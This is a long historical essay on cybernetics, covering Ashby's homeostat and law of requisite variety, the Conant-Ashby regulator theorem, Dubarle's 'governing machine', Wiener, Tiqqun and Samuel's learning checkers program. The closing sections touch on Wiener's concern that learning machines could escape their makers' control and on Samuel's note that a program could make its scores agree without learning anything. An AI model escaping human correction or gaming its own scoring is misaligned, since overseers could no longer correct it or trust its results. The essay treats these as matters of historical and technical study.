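Pickering calls the homeostat "ontological theatre", meaning that it acts out an idea of what the world is like. An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, acts out a world that people can know and predict. In a set of homeostats, no unit has any knowledge of the others. Each unit sends out a current, receives whatever comes back, and changes its own wiring if the result is too large. In *The Science of the Unknowable* (2006), Pickering calls this "performative" rather than representational, because the unit acts without first building a description of its surroundings. He contrasts it with later symbolic AI programs, which did work from such descriptions.

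The homeostat is the model for the argument of *The Cybernetic Brain*. According to Pickering, mainstream information science treats the unknown as something to conquer, so that whoever knows enough can dominate. Beer held that some systems, including the brain, the firm and the economy, are exceedingly complex, meaning that no one can ever know them fully and they can always surprise us, so people have to learn to cope with them. He later used the homeostat as his model when he tried to design a factory with a brain. *Cybernetics in Action*, a review of Pickering's book, sums up the resulting idea of the brain as "the organ of doing".

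Pickering admits that his account has a creative element and often differs from the standard one, even among cyberneticians. In *Pickering's Cybernetics* he names writers such as Haraway as potential allies and complains that the cybernetic mainstream ignores them. Goodwin's political criticism, in a review for boundary 2 online, is that cybernetics passed into the counterculture of northern California and that this technology of control has since arguably become part of the ruling ideology. Goodwin writes that Pickering recognises this but seems to have decided that so topical a matter would distract from his history. That is a reasonable choice for a historian, but it means the book can show what another future might have looked like without explaining how the present came about.

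The homeostat is also an odd symbol of the unknowable, because Ashby knew it well. He drew its wiring diagram, counted its combinations and proved that its eight variables determine its behaviour. Only an observer confined to one of its four boxes would be ignorant of the other three.

Ashby argued that an observer can learn everything about how a black box behaves and still not know what is in it. His 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes a heavy wheel that turns in liquid at the end of a spring, and an electrical circuit of coil, resistor and capacitor. With the right values, the two respond identically to every input. If the middle of each were covered, no one could tell them apart by testing them.

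Ashby did not see this as a reason to give up on mastery. He pointed out that if the wheel is too massive to test, or no one has built it yet, an engineer can experiment on the circuit instead. People can predict and control a thing without knowing what is inside it, which weakens the link Pickering makes between what people cannot know and what they cannot dominate.

### Who chose the limits

The homeostat can change its settings but not its goal. Ashby decided that the needles should stay near the centre and put the limits at 45 degrees. Pickering calls it "a device for staying the same" and reports that Grey Walter, who built the robot tortoises, sarcastically named it *Machina sopora*, roughly "sleepy machine".

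Ashby explained how someone could give an ultrastable system a different goal by changing only its sensor, while the system still did everything else for itself. Suppose the system keeps a reading between 0 and 10, and its sensor converts an outside quantity *a* into the reading 5*a* − 20. The system will then hold *a* between 4 and 6. With a sensor that sends 5*a* + 5 instead, the same system will hold *a* between −1 and 1. Ashby also imagined a mobile machine that seeks bright light through a red filter, and so moves towards red places. With a green filter, it would move towards green ones.

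Limits set in the wrong place are dangerous. Ashby cites a seven-year-old girl who was born unable to feel pain. Several times her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning unconcernedly against the hot stove. The girl could move away, but nothing prompted her to.

Someone who knows the limits can also use them to train the system. Ashby connected three units and decided that needle 2 should move opposite to needle 1. Whenever he pushed needle 1 and needle 2 moved the same way, he forced needle 3 past its limit, which made the switches move. After two punishments, the machine gave the response he wanted and kept giving it. He compared this to punishing a dog whenever it jumps into a chair. Only the dog adapts, since the trainer follows a rule he fixed in advance.

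Pickering finds the same arrangement in Ashby's psychiatry. Ashby thought of therapy as a set of homeostats in which one unit, the doctor, has fixed settings and the patient has to change until behaving more or less normally. He imagined a "Blitz therapy" in which patients would be hypnotized while on LSD and given electroconvulsive treatment while hypnotized. But in social planning, he pictured planners and the people they plan for adapting to each other. Pickering prefers this symmetric arrangement and traces it through the later British work.

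Mutual adaptation is better than Blitz therapy, but it gives the units less freedom than it may seem to. In Ashby's symmetric machine, any unit can upset the others until they change, but none can change the goal of coming to rest at the centre. A patient who could make the doctor adapt to him might still have no say in what counted as being well.

### Why random search runs out of time

Random trials are practical with four units, but Ashby saw that they become hopelessly slow as the number of connected parts grows. Suppose each part has a one-half chance of becoming stable in any given second. If all *N* parts have to become stable in the same second, the average wait is 2ᴺ seconds. If they can become stable one after another, and each stays stable while the next is changing, the average wait is only 2*N* seconds.

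| Parts | All at once | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 10 | 17 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 20 | 12 days | 40 seconds |
| 1,000 | about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries | 33 minutes |

The last row is Ashby's own example, with one correction. He gave about 8 minutes for a thousand parts that settle one after another, but his formula, the number of parts divided by the chance that a part settles in a given second, gives 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. He seems to have multiplied by one half instead of dividing by it. He made a similar slip in his example of watching cars for number plates that end in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. An observer waits for about ten billion cars on average if the ten must pass consecutively, but for a hundred, not Ashby's fifty, if other cars may come in between. Neither slip affects his argument, since the gap between the two cases remains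 enormous.

Ashby concluded that a large adaptive system cannot have every part acting on every other. A learner driver, for example, finds that changing gear makes the car swerve towards the pavement, and has to learn to change gear without affecting the steering. But a system of completely separate parts could not represent anything as complex as an animal. Ashby looked for something in between, and built a larger machine called DAMS in the 1950s. According to Pickering, the project failed.

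If the homeostat adapts to one situation and then to another, it usually has to start again when the first one returns. In 1969 the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert wrote that it was hard to speak of learning in a machine that "so relentlessly ignores its experience".

A more serious problem with regulating what one does not understand is that some trials are fatal, so acting first and adapting afterwards is sensible only where mistakes are survivable. Ashby imagined a homeostat connected to a powerful spring that would drag the needles away if they reached a particular position. The machine would do nothing to avoid that position, because nothing goes wrong until the needles get there. He noted that animals often fail in the same way, which is why people who poison vermin make sure that the first dose is lethal.

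### Six disturbances and three responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a limit on what any regulator can achieve, however it chooses its responses. By "variety" he meant the number of distinct states that something can take, or the logarithm of that number. The law has a condition, which is that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If the condition holds, then

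number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The table below gives a made-up case with six disturbances and three possible responses. The letters *a* to *f* are the outcomes.

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *e* | *c* |
| 2 | *b* | *f* | *d* |
| 3 | *c* | *a* | *e* |
| 4 | *d* | *b* | *f* |
| 5 | *e* | *c* | *a* |
| 6 | *f* | *d* | *b* |

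A regulator that always gives response A lets all six outcomes happen. If it gives A for disturbances 1 and 2, B for 3 and 4, and C for 5 and 6, only *a* and *b* occur. It cannot reduce the outcomes to one, because each outcome appears only once in each column, so three responses can bring at most three of the six disturbances to any one outcome. The minimum is therefore two outcomes, the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

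With logarithms the division becomes a subtraction. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the form

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, V(D) that of the disturbances and V(R) that of the responses. K stands for buffering, such as thick walls that soften changes in the weather before the heating has to respond. Without buffering, the example gives log₂6 − log₂3 = 1 bit, which is two outcomes. Ashby's own slogan, as the Cybernetics Society quotes it, was "only variety can destroy variety".

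The law gives a minimum, and a regulator may do much worse. If responses A, B and C all had the same effects, three would be no better than one. The regulator also needs information about which disturbance it faces. *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (Ashby, 1958) connects the law with a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much error a correction channel can remove from a message.

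People who quote the law often leave out its condition. Pickering, for instance, writes that a controller can succeed only if it has as much variety as its environment. But a thermostat has only two responses, heat and no heat, and it keeps a room comfortable through many kinds of weather. It can do this because the same response leaves the room comfortable in many of them, and because it can act again a few minutes later. Most states of an environment may make no difference to what is being regulated.

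This makes the law difficult to apply outside engineering. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls its use in managing institutions and whole nations "more art than science". No one has a complete list of the disturbances a government might meet, and people would disagree about which outcomes to count as different. A ministry that has the same remedy for every complaint can still take the law as a warning, but can't use it to work out how many remedies would be enough.

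### Must a regulator be a model?

Ashby's last well-known result seems to contradict the idea that one can regulate without a model of the world. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that making a model is a necessary part of regulation. They also criticized the way the homeostat works, calling regulation that waits for an error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some error must always occur first. By contrast, a cow in a stream of ice-cold air starts to warm itself before its blood has cooled, because its skin has already sensed the cold.

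In their theorem, the system is in some state *s*, the regulator gives some response *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

Here *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. The entropy is zero if the same outcome always happens, and it grows as the outcomes become more numerous and more evenly spread. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy as low as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds the same way to the same state of the system, so that *r* = *h*(*s*) for some function *h*.

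The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal regulator gave different responses to the same state, and these led to different outcomes, it could use the response with the more probable outcome more often. That would make the probabilities more unequal and reduce the entropy, which an optimal regulator has already minimized. So all its responses to any one state must lead to the same outcome. It can keep one response for each state and drop the others without loss, which leaves the function *h*.

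Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system because its responses are the system's states as mapped by *h*. This is a very thin sense of "model", since *h* may map every state to the same response. A paperweight keeps a sheet of paper in place in every wind, so the outcome never varies and, under the theorem, it is a model of the wind. On its page, the Cybernetics Society goes further and holds that a table must contain a model of itself to persist. Conant and Ashby themselves remarked that one might seem able to make almost any claim true, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions.

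"Good" has a narrow meaning here too. Entropy measures only how varied the outcomes are, so a ship that sinks on every voyage has an outcome entropy of zero. The theorem also covers only optimal regulators, and Conant and Ashby acknowledged that even an optimal one may not be a model if it is more complicated than necessary.

They also concluded that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. That may well be true, but the proof does not establish it, because it only compares finished regulators to show what the simplest of the best ones looks like and includes no process of learning.

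Understood in this way, the theorem does not refute Pickering. No unit of the homeostat contains a description of its surroundings that it could consult or use to make a forecast. But after Ashby attached the glass fibre, the machine settled on a combination of settings that worked only with the fibre there, so the settings carried some information about it. Whether that counts as a model depends mostly on how one defines the word. The example of the cow is better evidence against Pickering's emphasis, because it shows that Ashby wanted a regulator to use knowledge of causes wherever it could get any, and to keep trial and error for the rest.

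### More responses or fewer disturbances

The law of requisite variety has attracted both people who want more control and people who distrust control. On a humble reading, the law means that a controller's range of responses limits what they can do, whatever their authority. Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a summary of Ashby's textbook, highlights his case of the "very large system", which is too big for anyone to specify fully, so people must regulate it without ever wholly knowing it.

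Ashby (1956) wrote that "[w]e have built a civilization beyond our understanding" and that it was getting out of hand. His remedy was to build machines that could solve problems beyond the human intellect, and he thought that work on them could begin at once. He had been just as bold in 1948, when he suggested that the simplest way to find out how the making of a synthetic brain would end was "to make the thing and see".

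The law gives reason for humility about what a given controller can do, but not about what it should attempt. The result can be improved by adding responses, as Ashby hoped to do with his machines, or by removing disturbances. When the disturbances come from people, this can mean restricting what those people are allowed to do. A landlord with three remedies for six kinds of complaint could learn three more remedies, or he could write a lease that forbids three of the complaints. Either change would match his remedies to the complaints, but the second would do so by restricting his tenants.

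## The governing machine: cybernetics as a means of rule

A government has the landlord's problem on a larger scale, since it meets far more kinds of trouble than it has remedies for. On 28 December 1948, two months after Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared, the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* printed a review by Dominique Dubarle, "Towards the governing machine", in which he wondered whether a machine could do the governing instead. Dubarle was a Dominican friar and philosopher who, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, had trained in mathematical logic. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts his review among the first reactions to the book anywhere in the general press.

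### Politics as a game

Dubarle saw the new calculating machines as one kind of machine among many that gather information and turn it into knowledge or a decision. Others would read print aloud to the blind, search the world's libraries, forecast the path of an aircraft, run a postal cheque office or play chess. He saw no reason in principle why machines could not do the same kind of work for government.

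The machine would first collect information, for example on production and markets. It would combine this with the average psychology of the population to calculate how the situation was most likely to develop. In Wiener's English translation, the calculation also includes the "quantities which it is possible to measure". The French text, which the collective Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), has *mesures qu'il est possible de prendre*. This can also mean the steps that a government could take, which is how Triclot reads it. On that reading, the machine would do more than measure, because it would work out the probable result of each available policy and let a government choose between them before acting.

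Dubarle drew on the theory of games, developed by the mathematician John von Neumann, to explain how the state would use these forecasts. In this theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result also depends on what the others do. The state would be the best-informed player in every field and the only one coordinating all the separate decisions. It could therefore limit everyone else to a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan.

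Suppose the state wants farmers to sell their wheat at a fixed price, and one farmer considers holding back his crop until the price rises. The state knows how much wheat is in store and roughly how many other farmers are considering the same thing, so it can release enough grain to bring the price down just when he has to sell. He can sell at the fixed price or go bankrupt. Dubarle stressed that the state would win simply by playing the game, without any violence from outside the game.

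He offered two machines as evidence that this was possible in theory. He thought the anti-aircraft predictor showed that a machine could work with probabilities, and that the chess-playing machine, which engineers could at least conceive of, showed that a machine could choose a good move. He believed that gunners were already using anti-aircraft predictors of this kind, but Wiener's statistical one had never reached them.

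### Ignorance or goodwill

Dubarle himself pointed out a more serious obstacle. The rules of politics are incomplete, and they change over time, partly because the players react to the results. His example was the American election of November 1948, which Harry Truman won after the Gallup poll had forecast his defeat. The example only weakly supports the argument, because the forecast could have been wrong even if no voter reacted to it. The pollsters could have missed a late change of mind or asked the wrong people.

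A made-up case shows the problem more clearly. Each year a planning office announces what percentage of farmers it expects to plant wheat. It starts with a forecast of 60 and afterwards repeats the previous year's result. If farmers hear nothing, 50% of them plant wheat. If they hear a high forecast, they expect low prices, and some plant something else:

percentage planting wheat = 50 − *k* × (forecast − 50)

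| How farmers treat the forecast | Percentage planting wheat, year by year |
|---|---|
| They never hear it (*k* = 0) | 50, 50, 50 |
| They react mildly (*k* = 0.5) | 45, 52.5, 48.8 |
| They react strongly (*k* = 1.5) | 35, 72.5, 16.3 |
| They plant whatever the office announces | 60, 60, 60 |

Dubarle thought that only two conditions could make such a system stable. Either the mass of players is unaware of what is happening, so skilled players can exploit them and even deliberately keep them unaware, or the players have enough goodwill to leave the decisions to one or a few privileged leaders. The first condition corresponds to the first row, where the office can forecast well because the farmers know nothing, and the second to the last row, where it is always right because they obey.

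He overlooked the case in the second row, where people know the forecast and act on it freely, but the numbers still settle down because their reactions are mild. A government cannot count on this, because people decide for themselves how strongly to react.

Dubarle hoped the machine might make up for what he saw as the obvious failings of politicians, "for good or evil", but he feared what stability would require. In his view the century was wavering between endless turbulence and a political Leviathan that would make the all-powerful state in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* look like a pleasant joke. He thought a world state might be able to keep the masses happy on average only through deliberate injustice, and that anyone who saw this clearly would find it worse than hell. His practical suggestion was that cybernetic teams take on some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher.

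Dubarle was calmer by September 1950, when he wrote in the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. In the same issue, which was devoted to cybernetics, the editor Albert Béguin took up the old alarm, as Triclot recounts, and attacked technocrats who wanted to lead societies by statistics and efficiency alone. Triclot argues that the frightening idea of a governing machine had nevertheless helped to define the purpose of computers in France as the rational management of organisations. The French pioneer Louis Couffignal was then designing a computer modelled on an office full of human calculators, but the project failed in 1952. Riviere (2010), in *Allende la informatica y la revolucion*, still uses the governing machine to introduce the story of computing in socialist Chile.

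### The people behind the machine

Wiener called the review "very penetrating" and quoted it at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He agreed about the anthropologists and the philosopher but saw a different danger, that one person or a group of people would use the governing machine to increase their control over everyone else. The machine could not take control of humanity by itself, he wrote, because it did not have a thousandth of a human being's independent, purposeful behaviour.

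Political leaders might not even need the machine. They could achieve much the same with techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibilities as if they had been conceived mechanically. Wiener thought that both sides in the Cold War were already running a governing machine of this sort, in which "a machine-like group of men" used game theory to make policy. He suspected that the Russians had improved on the American version by allowing for the players' tiredness. He therefore read Butler's fantasy of machines conquering mankind as a figure of speech about what people do with machines. His worry that learning machines might escape their makers' control is a separate argument.

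He also thought the machine had a great weakness because it could not allow for the enormous range of things people might do. It could dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had practically disappeared, and fortunately no society had reached that state. This is only partly reassuring, because a ruler who wants better forecasts has a reason to make people more alike, just as Dubarle's skilled players have a reason to keep the others ignorant.

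Wiener complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but too little "know-what", by which he meant deciding what their purposes ought to be. Scientists who study human nature, he wrote, must know why they wish to control people. The Technology and Society article *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* places him among thinkers who believe humans long for mastery over nature, events and other people but will never achieve it. That view fits his scepticism about the machine better than it fits his fear of the people who might own one, since they could do great harm without achieving mastery. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that the social dangers he had warned about had "risen well above the horizon".

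### Orders without answers

Wiener used the control rooms of the Panama Canal to illustrate the kind of government he preferred. Orders go out to the towing locomotives, the sluices and the gates, and indicators show whether each has carried out its order. Without the indicators, the lock master might wrongly assume that a locomotive had stopped, and so run a battleship into the gates.

Wiener held that the same principle applies to states and armies. During the American Revolution, one British army marched down from Canada towards Saratoga, where another was supposed to meet it. Through carelessness, the orders for the second army never left England, and the first suffered a catastrophic defeat. Nobody had a routine for checking that the orders had arrived. Wiener concluded that the heads of governments, universities and companies must receive messages as well as send them, because their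 subordinates know facts that they do not.

Wiener was blunter about this in the 1950 edition of his book than in the 1954 edition. In his introduction to a later reprint, Steve Heims quotes the first edition's attack on organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, which Wiener called the ideal of "many Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government". Wiener wrote the book to protest against this "inhuman use of human beings". Heims regrets that the second edition is less forceful, and links its more philosophical tone to the political climate of the McCarthy years.

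The revised book still uses an ant colony as its comparison for a society that only issues orders, and Wiener supports the comparison with insect biology. Air reaches an insect's tissues by diffusing through narrow tubes, and the time this takes grows with the square of the tube's length. Insects therefore have to stay small, which leaves no room for a large nervous system. Metamorphosis also destroys most of what an ant might have learned when young. Since an adult ant can learn so little, it has to behave almost perfectly from the start of its adult life.

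Human beings may spend as much as 40% of a normal life learning. A fascist state that assigns each person from birth to be a ruler, soldier, peasant or worker wastes this advantage. Wiener thought this wrong because it degrades human nature, and dangerous because a society that limits how its members can adapt is less likely to survive the unexpected. He also saw this fault outside fascism. He mentioned businessmen who surround themselves with yes-men, and wrote that the United States would fall short of its own ideal as long as white supremacy remained the creed of much of the country.

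His moral argument is sound, but the argument from survival supports it less than he seems to have thought. The survival argument counts against rulers who do not listen, but not against those who listen carefully to get their way. A dictator with good informers has two-way communication, just as the lock master does.

Wiener distinguishes simple feedback, which corrects only the next action, from learning, which changes the general method. A police force that sends more officers to the scene of the last riot is using simple feedback. If it finds out that its patrols are provoking the riots and withdraws them, it has learned. But it still aims to keep the streets quiet, and people rioting over the price of bread have had no say in that aim.

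### Whom does cybernetics serve?

In the early 1950s, official Soviet publications attacked cybernetics as a tool of domination. In May 1950 the science journalist Boris Agapov ridiculed American excitement about thinking machines in the newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta* and counted Wiener among capitalism's "charlatans and obscurantists". Libraries then withdrew Wiener's *Cybernetics*. In October 1953 a contributor to the philosophical journal *Voprosy Filosofii*, writing as "Materialist", argued in "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?" that it served the American military. The 1954 *Short Philosophical Dictionary* called cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience that aimed to turn workers into extensions of the machine and to use machines to replace people who fought for their interests.

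This complaint about workers deserves an answer, and Wiener had said something similar to American union officials. But his Soviet critics presented his warnings about factories without workers as his wishes. Few of them had read him. Agapov relied on a single issue of *Time*, and only "Materialist" quoted *Cybernetics* directly. Newspaper editors were also looking for anything American to denounce, because the propaganda department had set them quotas.

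Meanwhile, Anatoly Kitov, a military computer scientist, had found the book in a secret library and decided it was serious science. In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, he and two colleagues published a favourable account in the same journal that had printed "Materialist". They avoided philosophy and presented Wiener as an American anti-capitalist. Russian translations of his books followed in 1958. By 1961 the Academy of Sciences had a Council on Cybernetics, which published *Cybernetics—in the Service of Communism*, and a Party Congress had declared the subject a major tool for creating a communist society.

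Some of this enthusiasm had little to do with governing. Geneticists and linguists whose work had been out of favour under Stalin could continue it as "biological" or "linguistic" cybernetics, and ambitious scientists used the word because it was fashionable. Still, the party had adopted for its own use a science that its writers had recently condemned as an instrument of rule. It had changed its mind about who would be using cybernetics, but this did not answer the complaint in the dictionary, because a worker who cannot correct the state's plan is no better off than one who cannot correct a factory owner's.

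Some socialists still think cybernetics would work differently under the right owner. Cosmonaut's *The Development and Significance of Cybernetics* reports renewed interest on the left in using cybernetics to organise socialism, and calls cybernetics an art of piloting both systems and oneself through chaos.

### Tiqqun and government by feedback

The French collective Tiqqun argues that a change of owner would solve nothing, because cybernetics is itself a project of government. Tiqqun published *The Cybernetic Hypothesis* in 2001, in the second issue of its journal, and used Dubarle's sentence about the governing machine as the first epigraph. The text is difficult to check because, as Winn (2010) notes in *Reading The Cybernetic Hypothesis*, it quotes many sources but gives no precise references.

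Tiqqun begins with liberalism, which justified the social order with Bernard Mandeville's *Fable of the Bees*, where private vices add up to the common good. Tiqqun argues that after the Second World War another fable took over, in which all behaviour can be programmed and reprogrammed, and the survival of a larger system "pilots" what each individual does. Tiqqun calls the result a new technology of government, which combines techniques that used to be separate, such as disciplining individuals, regulating populations, policing and advertising.

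Tiqqun draws on the American political scientist Karl Deutsch, whose book *The Nerves of Government* came out in 1963, ten years later than Tiqqun says. Deutsch recommended abandoning the idea of power as sovereign command and treating government as the coordination of information and decisions. According to Tiqqun, this requires sensors that capture all the information coming from the "subjects", ways of finding correlations in it, and closeness to every community.

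Small corrections can then happen wherever a deviation occurs, and people increasingly make the corrections themselves. Tiqqun gives the example of the internet, which lets firms learn what consumers prefer while shaping those preferences with advertising. As in Dubarle's game, little open force is necessary, but the state no longer has to threaten anyone with ruin.

Tiqqun is equally suspicious of democratic discussion. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had defended the unpredictability of dialogue against the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described society as a set of systems. Tiqqun replies that a demand for transparency is only a demand that information circulate perfectly, and that consensus pacifies people by managing their differences. It argues that communication "ends up serving control" unless people accept that it may turn out to be impossible. The group therefore sees no point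 in criticising cybernetics and wants to defeat it.

### What a ruler has to heed

Tiqqun is right that listening can make rule harder to resist. Suppose a transport authority has decided to close a village's bus route. It surveys the villagers and learns that they would protest during the school term but not in August, and that taxi vouchers would satisfy the six who complain most. It closes the route in August and gives those six people vouchers. Without the survey, it might have provoked a protest large enough to prevent the closure.

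The ignorance of rulers can thus protect the people they rule. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's school for senior civil servants, discussed this in a 1980 *Le Monde* article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted alongside Dubarle's. The average French person already appeared in about two hundred computer files. Kalfon wrote that clumsy administration had let people escape control and that computers were making this harder. But he wondered whether the chance to cheat was a freedom or just a convenience. He also agreed with Wiener about responsibility. People write the questions that the machines answer, he argued, and officials who hide behind the machines give up their own freedom.

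Much can also be said against Tiqqun. A survey is better than nothing if it reveals that the bus is the only way to reach the clinic and the authority changes its plan. When rulers depend on what people tell them, those people also gain some power, because they can lie or refuse to answer. The Invisible Committee's *Fuck Off Google* makes a charge similar to Tiqqun's against Facebook, which it describes as a new form of government already in operation, with policing as its essential function. Yet it concedes that people can turn such a system against its purpose, as revolutionaries have done by using Facebook to bring crowds into the streets.

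Much of Tiqqun's evidence concerns what cyberneticians hoped to do. Abraham Moles, for example, imagined a single global society protected against every future accident. Dubarle had already explained why such hopes might fail, and the forecasts in the wheat example go wrong when farmers react strongly enough. Tiqqun also says that Wiener took up a broad science of social regulation under Bateson's influence, which is hard to reconcile with Wiener's refusal when Bateson and Mead urged him to do so. The theory is also difficult to test, because if both force and consensus count as control, almost nothing a government did could show that it was controlling people less.

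More seriously, Tiqqun doesn't distinguish a survey from a binding vote. Both carry information from the villagers to the authority. The authority can decide what to do with survey answers and stop asking when they become inconvenient, but if the villagers win a binding vote, it has to keep the bus running.

A ruler who listens by choice can ignore what people say, so listening reduces domination only if the people who answer can change the goal or remove whoever set it. It also matters who gets to answer. If the whole county votes on the village bus, the town may outvote the village, even though the town has a train and needs the bus less.

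## The learning checkers program: a machine that outplays its maker

In 1950 Wiener did not believe that a governing machine could take control of humanity by itself. Ten years later he was much less confident, partly because of computer programs that played checkers. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written one that he said could learn to play better than he did. Wiener took such programs as a sign that people could lose effective control of the machines they build, but Samuel disputed this in print.

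### How the program chose a move

A computer cannot play checkers by working through every possible game. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), estimated that this would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. A machine that considered three choices every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries. His program, which ran on an IBM 704, instead looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. It normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and went further, up to 20, when pieces were about to be captured.

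The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Each *f* measures how far one side is ahead in some feature of the position, such as freedom to move, and each *w* is that feature's weight. Piece advantage is the lead in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men.

The opponent would try to keep the program from reaching the position with the best score, so the program rated each move by the lowest score his reply could produce. Suppose one move lets the opponent choose between positions that score +20 and −7, and another lets him choose between +4 and +3. The program rates the first move −7 and the second +3, so it makes the second.

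Samuel let the program find most of the weights for itself, but he fixed the sign of the piece advantage, which he regarded as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. If he had reversed the sign, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which each player tries to lose pieces, and practice would have made it better at losing them.

### Learning from its own errors

In the simplest form of learning Samuel tried, the program stored about 53,000 positions with their scores. When it looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position, it could use a score that already came from looking three moves further. This version learned to open well, but its middle game hardly improved, and Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

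The program also needed what Samuel called a sense of direction. A player with two kings against one can win from almost anywhere, so a program that checks only whether it is winning may move its kings about without ever finishing the game. Samuel reduced each score slightly for every move between it and the current position. The program then chose quick wins over slow ones and, when behind, slow defeats over quick ones.

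His more ambitious method changed the weights. He divided the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, in case Alpha had reached weights that no small change would improve.

A defeat does not show which of a player's thirty or so moves caused it, so Alpha used a quicker measure of error. It saved its score for the present position and, on its next turn, compared this with the score it got by looking ahead from the new position. If the first score was 5 and the second was 9, the first was probably too low, so the features that had raised it should get more weight and those that had lowered it should get less.

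One comparison could easily mislead, so the program kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with the errors:

new value = old value + (±1 − old value) ÷ *N*

The program used +1 when the feature's contribution had the same sign as the error and −1 when the signs differed. *N* started at 16 and rose in steps to 256 as the feature stayed in use. If a new feature's contribution matched the sign of its first error, its value therefore rose from 0 to only about 0.06. The feature with the highest value received the largest weight, and the others received much smaller ones. For example, a feature with a third of the top feature's value had an eighth of the top feature's weight. If a feature's value became negative, the program reversed the sign of its weight.

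Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. It regularly moved the least useful of these to the back of a reserve list and replaced them with others.

The learning process was a feedback loop, and at first it was unstable. The program compared each new score with an old one calculated before it changed its weights, and the weights swung back and forth. Samuel likened this to the effect of a long delay in an electrical feedback loop. A helmsman steering by an old compass reading has the same problem. Samuel fixed it by having the program recalculate the old score with the new weights.

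Samuel also noticed that a program could make its earlier and later scores agree without learning anything about checkers. For example, it could score every position by the number of squares on the board, which never changes. The scores would always match but be useless for choosing a move. He prevented this by making piece advantage a permanent part of the score.

### How good it was

In the first series of tests, Alpha and Beta played 28 games.

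| Games | Alpha's results | Quality of play, as Samuel described it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 won, 4 lost | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 won, 1 lost | Steadily improving but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 won, 2 lost | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 won, 5 lost | Approaching that of a better-than-average player |

Beta, Alpha's opponent, had been taking over Alpha's weights, so it had improved along with Alpha. Alpha's poor results in the last seven games therefore do not mean that Alpha was getting worse.

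The learning was erratic, partly because bad play by the opponent often distorted it. When an opponent blundered, Alpha's position suddenly looked better, and Alpha credited features that had not caused the improvement. Samuel made the corrections after these sudden improvements less drastic and brought in new features more slowly. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, drew 6 and lost 4. He warned that these figures were not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, since a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights part of the time.

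In the abstract of his paper, Samuel goes further than these tests, claiming that a computer can learn, in eight or ten hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program. That is believable, but it depends on how well the programmer plays. After 28 games the program still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a double corner. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported great improvement but said the program still could not outplay masters.

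He was harsher in a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980). He wrote that even players who were not masters had found some of the program's basic weaknesses and could lead it into positions where it played very badly. He now called its learning "more a triumph of brute speed" than proof that the method had much merit.

### Ashby's question

In 1952, some years before Samuel's results, Ashby argued in "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" that a machine could do so, because the good moves do not have to come from the designer's own knowledge of chess. He can supply a source of random variation and a way of selecting what works, and the machine can then find moves that he would never have thought of.

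Samuel's program supports this answer, although it did not search at random. With 16 features, there are 65,536 ways to choose just the signs of the weights. A machine that tried these combinations at random, playing only one game with each, would need tens of thousands of games to get through them. Samuel's program became a reasonable player after 28 games because it used each error to work out which way to move the weights.

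Samuel also supplied much more than Ashby's argument requires. He wrote the list of features, and he knew of no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. Some ideas that expert players seemed to use were missing because he could not define them. His knowledge therefore limited which features the program could consider, but not how well it could weigh them against each other. He had begun without knowing the right weights, or even which should be positive.

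### Why correction may come too late

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) entirely rejected a belief he thought most people held, that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it and that its maker can therefore always step in and change what it does. He wrote that checkers programs of this kind had beaten their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and practice, and that they showed originality in both their tactics and the weights they gave to different considerations.

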